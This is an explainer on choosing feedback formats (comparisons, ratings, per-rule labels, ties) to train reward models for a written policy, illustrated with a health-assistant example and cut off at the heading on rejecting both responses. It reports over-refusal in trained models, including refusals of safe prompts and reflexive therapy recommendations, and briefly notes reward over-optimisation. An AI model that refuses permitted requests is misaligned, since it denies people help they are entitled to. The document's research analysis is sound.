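# Choosing a feedback format to enforce rules: comparisons, ratings and per-rule judgements

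## From a written rule to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but cannot write as a program, such as tact or good sense about risk. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. It is now one part of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

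Developers often want a model to follow a policy, meaning a written set of rules for how it should behave, as well as give good answers in general. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" also means the trained model itself.) A well-known example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of intended model behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* described the document as combining a few hard rules, which users and outside developers could not override, with a larger set of defaults, which they could. Each rule had a level of authority, and when two rules conflicted, the one with the higher level applied. OpenAI called the document "an interface, not an implementation" and added that no single method teaches a model everything in it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that outsiders do not know exactly how OpenAI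 uses the Model Spec when collecting training data.

To train a model on a written policy, someone has to turn its rules into questions that people can answer about particular responses. The choice of question determines how much of the policy the training signal captures.

### How a judgement reaches the model

The developer starts with a model already trained on example questions with good answers, and gathers prompts like those users will send. The model then generates several responses to each prompt. Because generation is partly random, the responses differ, and some will fit the policy better than others.

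Raters, the people who judge responses, then work from written instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents with many corner cases and priorities. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a developer might want raters to play. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply evidence about some fact (including what the community finds offensive), or hold a degree of authority as representatives of the public. Enforcing a written policy belongs mostly to the first role. The question "Which best fits company policy?" suits that role, and the designers are free to overrule a rater who misreads the rules. If raters are asked only which response they prefer, their own taste can decide the answer.

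When several raters judge the same responses, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. People cannot judge every response that a model produces during training, so the developer uses the judgements to train a reward model that stands in for the raters. The reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which converts the internal representation of a prompt and a response into a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the raters' judgements as closely as possible.

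In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so training also reinforces answers that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

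In one variant, an AI system called a grader does the rater's job and can answer the same kinds of question. Another variant, the popular Direct Preference Optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With either variant, the developer still has to choose a feedback format.

The reward model is usually trained without the text of the policy. Its inputs are prompts and responses, and its targets are the raters' answers. If raters only say which response is better, training has to recover the rule they applied from patterns across thousands of cases. That can work, but it depends on the data including the right cases.

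### A health assistant with three rules

Suppose a company runs a health assistant under a short policy:

- R1: never give a personal dose of a prescription medicine. This is a prohibition, and it outranks the other two rules.
- R2: do not lecture the user.
- R3: answer the permitted part of the question.

Real policies contain rules much like these. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow on 23 short rules, including one against giving medical advice. An example that OpenAI gives from the Model Spec parallels R2. A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the rule-breaking answer opens with ethical questions the user ought to consider first.

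A user of the health assistant asks how much of a blood-pressure pill to take tonight, and what the pill does. The model generates four responses:

- A gives a dose, pleasantly, and explains the pill. It breaks R1.
- B gives a dose, explains the pill and scolds the user for not knowing. It breaks R1 and R2.
- C politely refuses to discuss any of it. It breaks R3.
- D declines to give a dose, explains what the pill does and says whom to call about the amount. It breaks nothing.

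Under the policy, the order from best to worst is D, C, A, B. The difficult pair is C and A. C is an over-refusal that declines a permitted request and gives the user no help, while A is friendly and answers both questions. A rater without the policy at hand could easily prefer A, but C must rank higher because R1 outranks R3.

### What each format would record

Feedback formats differ in whether the rater judges a response alone or against others. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Judging a response alone is convenient for detailed feedback, but the rater has no reference point and must work hard to stay consistent. A comparison provides a reference point, but it makes sense only when the responses are comparable.

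An overall preference is a judgement of which response is better, all things considered. An absolute rating places one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. With multi-attribute scores, the rater rates the same response on several such scales, one for each quality. A per-rule judgement is a label for whether the response broke one named rule.

Developers can also mix these formats. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then compare two responses on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. Raters could also choose a both-unacceptable option, "Neither response is valid", when both responses were too bad to be worth comparing.

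A rater who applied the health assistant's policy faithfully might leave the records below. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Format | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference (place among the four) | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Absolute rating (1 to 7) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Multi-attribute scores (safety, tone, helpfulness; 1 to 5 each) | 1, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 4 | 5, 5, 1 | 5, 5, 4 |
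| Per-rule judgement (rules broken) | R1 | R1, R2 | R3 | none |

The ranking amounts to six comparisons, one for each pair of responses, but in practice a rater often sees only one pair. A rater who saw only A and B would record that A is better, unless there was an option to mark both as unacceptable. The attribute scores hold more detail, but someone still has to combine the three numbers into one reward, and simply adding them would give A and C the same total.

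### Three losses

A recorded judgement becomes a training signal through a loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model's output fits that judgement. Training lowers the average loss over all the judgements. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard losses for two of the formats, which are squared error for ratings and a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons. Per-rule judgements use the ordinary loss for yes/no classification. Below, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward that the reward model assigns to $y$.

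**Comparisons.** The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one response, $y_1$, to another, $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

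Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If the reward is 2 for D and 0 for A, the model predicts that a rater will choose D with probability 0.88. Each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. Odds also multiply across comparisons, so if they are 2 to 1 for D over C and 3 to 1 for C over A, they must be 6 to 1 for D over A. Because only the difference counts, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

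Kaufmann and colleagues describe one way to derive the formula, which assumes that every option has a true value and that the rater perceives it with some random error. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, the Bradley-Terry probabilities follow exactly. An occasional vote for A over C is then treated as a perceptual error. But if most raters vote that way, the fitted rewards will rank A above C, regardless of the policy.

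Write $y_c$ for the response that the rater chose and $y_r$ for the one that the rater rejected. The loss is

$$L_{\text{comparison}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where log is the natural logarithm. With the rewards above, a rater's choice of D over A gives a loss of 0.13. The opposite choice gives 2.13, and training would respond by pushing the two rewards towards each other.

**Ratings.** Here the target is the number that the rater gave, $s$, and the loss is the squared distance from it:

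$$L_{\text{rating}} = \big(s - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

If a rater gives response A a 2 and the reward model outputs 3.5, the squared error is 2.25. This loss depends on only one response. The reward is in the units of the rating scale, so an output near 2 means "about as bad as the things raters mark 2". When raters score several attributes, the reward model has one output per attribute. Wang and colleagues used five and trained each on its own squared error.

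**Rule labels.** A per-rule judgement is a yes or a no. Let $v = 1$ if the rater found that response $y$ broke rule $k$, and $v = 0$ if not. The model's output is now a probability, $q(x,y,k)$, that a rater would find a violation, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{rule}} = -\big[v \log q(x,y,k) + (1-v)\log\big(1 - q(x,y,k)\big)\big]$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero at a time. For A and R1, where $v = 1$, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. A high $q$ counts against the response, so training has to reward $1 - q$.

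Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow's rule model to output Yes or No when given a dialogue and the text of one rule. Because the rule was part of the input, one model could cover all the rules. They also trained a separate reward model on overall preferences and added the two signals together for reinforcement learning.

A developer can combine feedback formats. *MAVRL* (2026) presents an algorithm that fits a single reward model to several kinds of feedback at once. The core of the model is the same for all of them, and the meaning of a comparison or a rating depends entirely on the formula that connects it to the reward. This is a convenient way to think about the formats generally, since a judgement affects the reward only through its loss, and the loss can use only what the rater wrote down.

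### Four questions for any format

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) derives seven quality criteria for feedback from a survey of 141 papers. One is expressiveness, which is how much of their knowledge and preferences people can convey. For a written policy, assessing expressiveness means answering three fairly concrete questions, and a fourth question concerns the raters.

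*Can the format mark a response as forbidden?* The health company wants A and B never to reach a user, however they compare with the alternatives. A ranking cannot express this because it only orders responses, with no point below which they are forbidden. A rating can if the developer sets a threshold between forbidden and permitted responses and raters know where it is. A "yes" under R1 directly marks the response as forbidden.

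An overall rating doesn't show which rule a response broke. A and C both fall short of D, one because it gives too much and the other because it gives too little, but a developer who had only their ratings, 2 and 4, could not tell which fault to correct in which response. Attribute scores are more informative to the extent that the attributes match the rules. "Safety" is close to R1, but a low safety score could also reflect a mistake about side effects.

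An overall preference expresses priority between rules well. A rater who places C above A has applied the priority of R1 over R3, and the recorded preference reflects that. Per-rule judgements show one violation for A and one for C, but not that the first is worse, so the developer has to supply that information separately.

A feedback format that could express the whole policy would still be of little use if two raters gave the same response different labels. Coyne names two common checks. Developers can compare raters' labels with their own "gold" labels, which tests whether raters read the policy as its authors do, or they can measure inter-rater agreement, which tests whether raters read it the same way as each other. If raters share a misreading, only the comparison with gold labels will reveal it.

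The usual measures of inter-rater agreement, kappa and alpha, correct for chance. In the simplest version, Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at that rater's usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters a great deal for rules that models seldom break. Suppose two raters each find a violation of R1 in 10% of responses and agree on 90% of all cases. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82%, so kappa is only 0.44.

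## What one overall preference can say about a rule

An overall preference consists only of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $c$, which is 1 if the rater prefers $y_1$ and 0 if the rater prefers $y_2$. The rater may have considered the whole policy, and may know that the better response is still unfit to send or that a single rule decided the comparison by a wide margin, but the label doesn't record either fact.

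### A ranking without a threshold

Suppose a reward model gives the health assistant's responses rewards of 3 for D, 2 for C, 1 for A and 0 for B, which is the order the policy requires. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater will choose A over B with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Subtracting 5 from every reward gives −2 for D, −3 for C, −4 for A and −5 for B. This probability stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the rewards, so comparisons cannot distinguish the two sets, however many are collected. Yet a developer who blocks everything below 1.5 would block A and B under the first set and all four responses under the second.

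The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name, contains a proof that adding any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)+f(x)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)+f(x)} + e^{r(x,y_2)+f(x)}} = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The factor $e^{f(x)}$ appears in every term and cancels. A forbidden response to one prompt and a good response to another can therefore both have a reward of 1.

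In practice the scores are less arbitrary than this, because one network scores replies to every prompt and tends to treat similar text alike. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a reward model trained only on comparisons to score a separate set of conversations that other researchers had labelled harmful or not. The harmful replies scored significantly lower. A cutoff on such scores might be useful, but setting it would require harm labels.

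Reinforcement learning itself does not need the constant. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best attainable model gives each response the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Adding $f(x)$ multiplies every response to a prompt by the same factor, which again cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes this result too, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) restates it for training that rewards the model for keeping its answers varied.

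### The price of a prohibition

If raters can't mark both responses as unacceptable, a rater who sees only A and B has to choose A. The comparison loss then raises A's reward relative to B's, although both responses give the user a dose.

The choice between A and C weighs the prohibition against helpfulness. Suppose the reward is helpfulness minus a fixed penalty for giving a dose. If A is 4 units more helpful than C but its reward is 1 unit lower, the penalty must be 5. A response that gave a dose and was 6 units more helpful than C would then get a higher reward than C. Under the policy, no amount of helpfulness should justify giving a dose, but enough helpfulness can outweigh any finite penalty. The developer also hasn't chosen the penalty. Training sets it based on whichever pairs the raters happened to see, and one vote for C over A suggests only that it is more than 4.

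### The case for comparisons

Developers accept these limits partly because comparisons are easy to collect. A rater reads two answers and picks one. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) also asked raters how much the better response was worth in money, and the raters reported that each item took roughly 6–10% longer with this extra question.

Comparisons also don't require raters to learn a shared scale. Two raters can agree about every pair even if one is stricter and gives a 4 where the other gives a 6. And comparisons can separate responses that would get the same rating. For example, if a second version of D also listed the symptoms that call for urgent help, raters might give both versions a 7, yet most would prefer the longer one.

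However, such fine choices are noisy. As Bai and colleagues collected data from better models, their final reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 74% for the earliest responses to 70% for an intermediate set and 67% for the latest. Whether comparisons train better models than ratings do is a separate question that needs matched tests.

The argument that comparisons are enough to enforce a written policy has four premises:

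1. The policy puts the possible responses to a prompt in order.
2. Raters can apply that order.
3. Enough compared pairs allow a reward model to recover it.
4. Training needs only the order.

### Does the policy give one order?

The health assistant's policy ranks A, B, C and D, but it doesn't rank every pair of responses. If one response lectures the user and another skips part of the question, R2 and R3 conflict, and the health company never said which matters more. The policy also doesn't rank two responses that both comply. Raters still have to choose in these cases, and they will use their own taste.

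The combined preferences of raters with different tastes may not form a single order, even when each rater is consistent. For example, suppose a rater who cares most about safety ranks three responses X, Y, Z, one who cares most about tone ranks them Y, Z, X, and one who cares most about completeness ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce it, because X would have to score above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X.

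Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if there are no such cycles. They also show that with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This second result assumes that each rater's ranking is partly random, with every ranking possible. A policy with clear priorities is meant to prevent that randomness, since raters who apply it faithfully all produce the same ranking. So cycles are a problem mainly when raters judge by general taste or when a written policy doesn't cover the case.

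*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) raises a broader doubt about whether human preferences can serve as a reward function. Reinforcement learning developed around control problems, such as using the least energy, where the reward function is stable and success is well defined. Human preferences drift over time, and some economists doubt that anyone can measure them. A policy helps here too, because the developer sets the order of preference, which stays the same until the developer revises the document.

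### Can raters apply it?

Even a rater who knows the policy well may miss a violation. Suppose response A is warm and well organised, and mentions the dose in its fourth paragraph. A hurried rater sees a friendly response next to a refusal and picks the friendly one.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds a model of this situation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in reward that a careful rater would find between two responses. The log-odds that an actual rater picks the first one are

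$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much attention the relevant difference receives (it is unrelated to the penalty strength above), and $\eta$ is a default pull towards one response, regardless of its merit. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with $\eta = 0$ and the same $\beta$ for every pair.

If raters split evenly, the two responses may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that few raters notice. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns a small difference in reward in both cases. When the rule is a prohibition, the second case is dangerous because the model barely penalizes the violation.

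Defaults do more harm because they can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose C is 1 unit better than A, but raters give the difference little attention, with $\beta = 0.3$, and their liking for friendly answers adds 0.8 to the log-odds of A. The log-odds of C over A are then $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$, so raters choose C only 38% of the time and the fitted reward ranks A above C. Xing shows that when a default works like a fixed bonus for each response, such as a general liking for familiar formats or concise answers, the fitted reward includes all of it. The reward model then fits the data perfectly, so checking the fit will not reveal the problem. More labels of the same kind don't help either, because many combinations of reward, attention and default predict the same choices.

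A single choice can reveal very little about the size of a difference. Xing reanalysed a perceptual experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people took longer over close calls. Participants also differed about sixfold in how strongly the same difference affected their choices. Judging angles is far simpler than judging a medical answer, but annotation platforms could record response times just as easily.

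### Can enough pairs recover the order?

Under favourable assumptions, comparisons can recover the true reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that a neural network trained on enough comparisons converges to the true reward, up to an additive constant, if raters' errors are of the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

The reward model has to generalise a great deal from its comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing models. It had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in just one comparison. The reward model can rank it only by its resemblance to other responses, so it may never rank a rare kind of violation reliably.

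Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from Xing, three responses X, Y and Z have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose X over Y 60% of the time, X over Z 60% of the time and Y over Z 88% of the time, perhaps because the fault in Z is obvious only next to Y. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for X over Z should equal the sum of those for X over Y (0.4) and Y over Z (2.0), which is 2.4, but the observed value is 0.4. The best fit, with Z set at 0, gives X about 0.98 and Y about 1.11, so the model wrongly ranks Y first.

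Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. They accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.008$). The resulting loss of fit was small. The inconsistencies could have come from pooling different prompts and voters, so they are weak evidence for the attention theory in particular, but they do show that no single score per model fully explains real votes.

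### Does training need only the order?

The order of the rewards is enough for some uses. Sun and colleagues point out that if a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, it will keep the same response after any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order. Order alone is not enough for reinforcement learning, which trains on the reward values themselves.

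The size of the rewards, as well as their order, affects how often the trained model gives a dose. Suppose the starting model produces D, C, A and B equally often and $\beta = 1$. With rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the formula for the best attainable model shows that the trained model still gives a dose 12% of the time. Doubling the rewards to 6, 4, 2 and 0 keeps the order the same but lowers the figure to 1.8%. Bai and colleagues used the reward model's score directly as the reward, but noted that there was no good reason to do so and that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might improve the worst outputs.

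The spread of rewards also affects how fast a model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to most of what the starting model produces. A reward model that orders pairs more accurately is therefore not always better for training.

Gaps matter most when training has to trade one prompt against another. Training raises the average reward over all prompts, and the model has limited capacity to improve on all of them at once. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one candidate model fixes a critical medical error on one of three prompts, and a second has slightly better style on the other two. The second wins two comparisons out of three, but if the medical fix is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, the first is far better.

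It can be proved that no algorithm working only from comparisons can always find the preferred model. Two developers can agree about which response is better on every prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompts matter more. Their comparison data are identical, so any such algorithm must give them the same model, and at least one of them gets the wrong one. Adding a constant to all the rewards on a prompt doesn't change which model is best, but widening the gaps between rewards on one prompt and not on another can.

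The Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap between two responses from how often raters choose each one, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that two comparisons can produce nearly the same frequencies even when their stakes differ. Almost everyone will prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and almost everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice.

Their experiments suggest that such trades happen in real training. When they trained a model on ordinary comparisons, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of 100 held-out examples ended up higher than at the start. They then trained a model on the amounts of money that raters had assigned to about 25,000 pairs. It matched raters' preferred responses about as often as a model trained on plain comparisons (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when they weighted each case by its stated value (56.7%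 against 52.8%). The health company would want training to shift effort in the same way, from wording to doses.

### Is it enough to rank a refusal first?

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a threshold if a permitted response is available on every prompt, and one usually is, because the model can refuse. If C has a higher reward than A, training moves probability from A to C, even though nobody marked A as forbidden. As long as every permitted response outranks every forbidden one, the highest-ranked response is always permitted. This answers the threshold objection well if the gap in reward between permitted and forbidden responses is wide enough and raters compare the two kinds with each other.

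In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose between two responses at each turn. In one task, the workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more *harmful* response, from which the conversation continued. For training, the researchers then treated the other response as the preferred one. They collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

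The workers had no detailed policy and used their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, however serious the harm.

Because the two questions were asked separately, workers didn't have to choose between A and C. Someone still had to decide how much weight to give each question, and that weighting now depended on the mixture of data. Reward models trained mainly on one question did much worse than chance on the other, while models trained on both, especially large ones, learned to handle both.

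Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, later audited the dataset. They read 4,200 of the conversations that counted as the harmless choice and sorted them by what the model had actually done:

| Conversation counted as the harmless choice | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: the model failed to answer, for example with nonsense or a repeated question | 44.5% |
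| Harmful: the response was only less bad than the alternative | 43.7% |

The last group consists of pairs like A and B. The auditors call this an "illusion of choice", because users of the dataset may assume that each preferred response is good. Each conversation had only one annotator, so the exact shares are uncertain, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to make most of the preferred responses acceptable.

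The unhelpful group matters for R3. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older language models on the data and tested them on prompts that were unsafe or only sounded unsafe. The models refused between 44% and 63% of the unsafe prompts, compared with at most 1.4% for models trained on the helpfulness data alone. They also refused between 16% and 34% of the safe prompts, compared with about 0.1%. Some of these refusals were apologies for not understanding the question, similar to the failed answers that raters had preferred to harmful ones.

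Bai and colleagues had seen over-refusal in their own early models, some of which recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They explained that a flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on red-teaming prompts, and that their data showed models what to avoid but not what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. They partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and recommended that others ask raters for the best response instead of the worst. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) described how Anthropic had trained a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Crowdworkers preferred this assistant to models trained on the earlier labels.

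Better pairs would solve much of this. If raters had compared C and D as often as A and B, the model could have learned that a partial answer is better than a refusal. But some tasks need a threshold no matter how good the pairs are.

One is filtering data. A developer who generates four responses per prompt and keeps the best for further training will keep a forbidden response whenever all four give a dose. Another is blocking outputs, because there is often only one response and nothing to compare it with. The developer could score a standard refusal to the same prompt and block any response with a lower reward. The unknown constant $f(x)$ then cancels, and the refusal serves as a rough threshold. But this would also block a response that scolds the user and then refuses, which is poor but allowed. Any errors in ranking A against C would also lead to errors in blocking.

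Reporting a violation rate also requires judging each response by itself. A new version of the health assistant could win 90% of its comparisons with the old one only because it is more polite when it gives out doses.

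## Preference strength, ties and the option to reject both responses

A developer can learn more from a comparison if raters can also say how much better the preferred response is, declare a tie, or reject both responses. Preference strength and ties describe only the gap between the two responses. A rater who rejects both judges that each falls below a minimum standard, and the health company wants to know whether A and B do.

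### How much better?

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave raters written definitions for three levels of preference strength. A response was "slightly better" if the difference was minor or a matter of taste, and the two followed instructions and stated facts equally well. It was "better" if, for example, it was clearly stronger but the other was still appropriate. It was "much better" if, for example, it was correct and the other was not, or if there was a major difference in readability. A developer could define the levels more narrowly around a policy, for instance by reserving "much better" for pairs in which only one response breaks R1, so that the label carries some information about the rule.

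Let $m$ be the strength: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. Two losses make use of it:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The margin loss comes from the work on Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss. Suppose a rater calls D much better than A, and the reward model currently scores them 2 and 0. The ordinary comparison loss is 0.13. The margin loss is 1.31, and it falls to 0.13 only when the gap between the scores reaches 5. The scaled loss is 0.38, which has the same effect as showing the reward model this pair three times and doesn't require a gap of any particular size.

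The two losses can rank responses differently. Suppose six of ten raters find A slightly better than C because it is friendlier, while the other four notice the dose and call C much better. Plain comparisons favour A by 6 to 4. The scaled loss gives A a weight of 6 and C a weight of 12, so C gets the higher reward. The margin loss still ranks A first, by about 0.4, because more raters prefer A, even though the four who prefer C do so more strongly. For a prohibition that some raters overlook, the scaled loss is the safer choice, and it also trained the better reward model in Wang and colleagues' own tests.

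Strength labels are noisy, however. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on direction and strength together with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and got 0.489. They raised it to 0.843 by keeping the three most similar votes on each pair and dropping pairs where even those three votes differed widely. This filtering is bound to raise agreement, so the first figure better reflects how consistently people judge strength.

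*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on preference strength improves a reward model. The method sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest within a group, such as the comparisons by one rater, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. Because it uses only the order within each group, it doesn't matter if one rater calls preferences "clear" more readily than another. The researchers applied it to MultiPref, a dataset in which crowdworkers judged each pair four times and marked every preference as slight or clear. They measured the results on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

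Using the stated strength raised the score by 0.6 percentage points over a plain Bradley-Terry model, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.414$). Using agreement among the four raters as the measure of strength raised it by 3.0 points and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the plain model's final score. Response time did poorly, although it had been informative in the perceptual experiment that Xing reanalysed. MultiPref's raters also had to fill in categories and justifications, which may have hidden how long the choice itself took. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that stated strength helped little because self-reports are noisy and because the method can only learn from groups that contain both labels.

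Agreement among raters is a risky substitute for preference strength when the aim is to enforce a rule, because it measures how obvious a difference is. If some raters overlook the dose in A, the votes will split and the method will treat the preference for C as weak, while all four raters might agree about a spelling mistake.

Neither loss sets a threshold for acceptable responses, regardless of where the preference strength comes from. Both depend on $r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$, so any constant added to both rewards cancels. The label "A is much better than B" can therefore be correct even when the rules forbid both responses.

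### Ties

A tie records that the rater saw no difference worth reporting. The usual way to include ties in the Bradley-Terry model is an extension that Davidson published in 1970, which Butler and Whelan (2000) describe in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Writing $d$ for the gap $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, the probability of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

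where $\nu$ sets how readily raters call ties. With $\nu = 1$, raters call a tie a third of the time when the rewards are equal and 24% of the time when the gap is 2. If they don't call a tie, their choice follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. In the Rao-Kupper model, an older alternative, a rater names a winner only when the perceived gap exceeds a fixed amount.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Two good versions of D, each with a reward of 3, are exactly as likely to tie as two versions of A that each give a dose and have a reward of 1. Training also treats the two pairs alike. In some of the data collection for Sparrow, raters could declare a tie, and Glaese and colleagues then trained the reward model towards an even split between the responses. This brings the two rewards together but doesn't determine whether they should be high or low.

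Ties are common when raters can choose them. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined about 160,000 votes from three Chatbot Arena datasets, of which 30–40% were ties. Chatbot Arena traditionally treats a tie as evidence that two models are equally strong and moves their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues found little support for this. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, as rated by GPT-4.1, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings. Not updating ratings after ties improved predictions of later votes, which still included ties, by 0.5–3.0% on average, depending on the rating system.

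This means that a tie is mostly information about the prompt. It is still consistent with Davidson's model as applied to single responses, because a strong model and a weak one can both answer an easy question correctly, and the gap between those two responses is then small.

How a developer handles ties affects the estimated gaps. Suppose the true gap between C and A is 1, and raters follow the Rao-Kupper model, choosing C 47.5% of the time, A 11% of the time and a tie 41.5% of the time. If the developer removes the tie option and raters flip a coin whenever they would have called a tie, C gets 68% of the votes and the Bradley-Terry model estimates a gap of 0.77. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that coin-flipping always shrinks the gap in this way. If the developer instead allows ties but discards them, the estimate is 1.47. Under Davidson's model,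 discarding ties would leave the estimate at 1, so the direction and size of the error depend on how raters decide when to call a tie.

A gap that is too small matters for a prohibition because the trained model will give doses more often than it should. How much it matters in practice is uncertain. Liu and colleagues found that modelling ties improved training, but their tie labels came from language models because few human datasets contain any.

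Counting each tie as half a win and half a loss has the same shrinking effect as the coin flip. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares 30 versions of the Bradley-Terry, Davidson and Rao-Kupper models on Chatbot Arena votes, including this method. Butler and Whelan consider the method workable if the goal is only to estimate relative strength, not the probability of each outcome.

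In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) deliberately discards ties to give the most favourable case for telling two models apart. If a new health assistant wins 42 votes, loses 28 and ties 30, it has 60% of the decisive votes, but only 57% if each tie counts as half a win. Lee found that other ways of handling ties reduced the measured lead and increased the number of judgements needed to confirm it. Discarding ties is reasonable when the question is which model people like more. But the health company also needs to know whether both answers in each tie were good or both gave doses, and an ordinary tie doesn't record the difference.

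### Rejecting both

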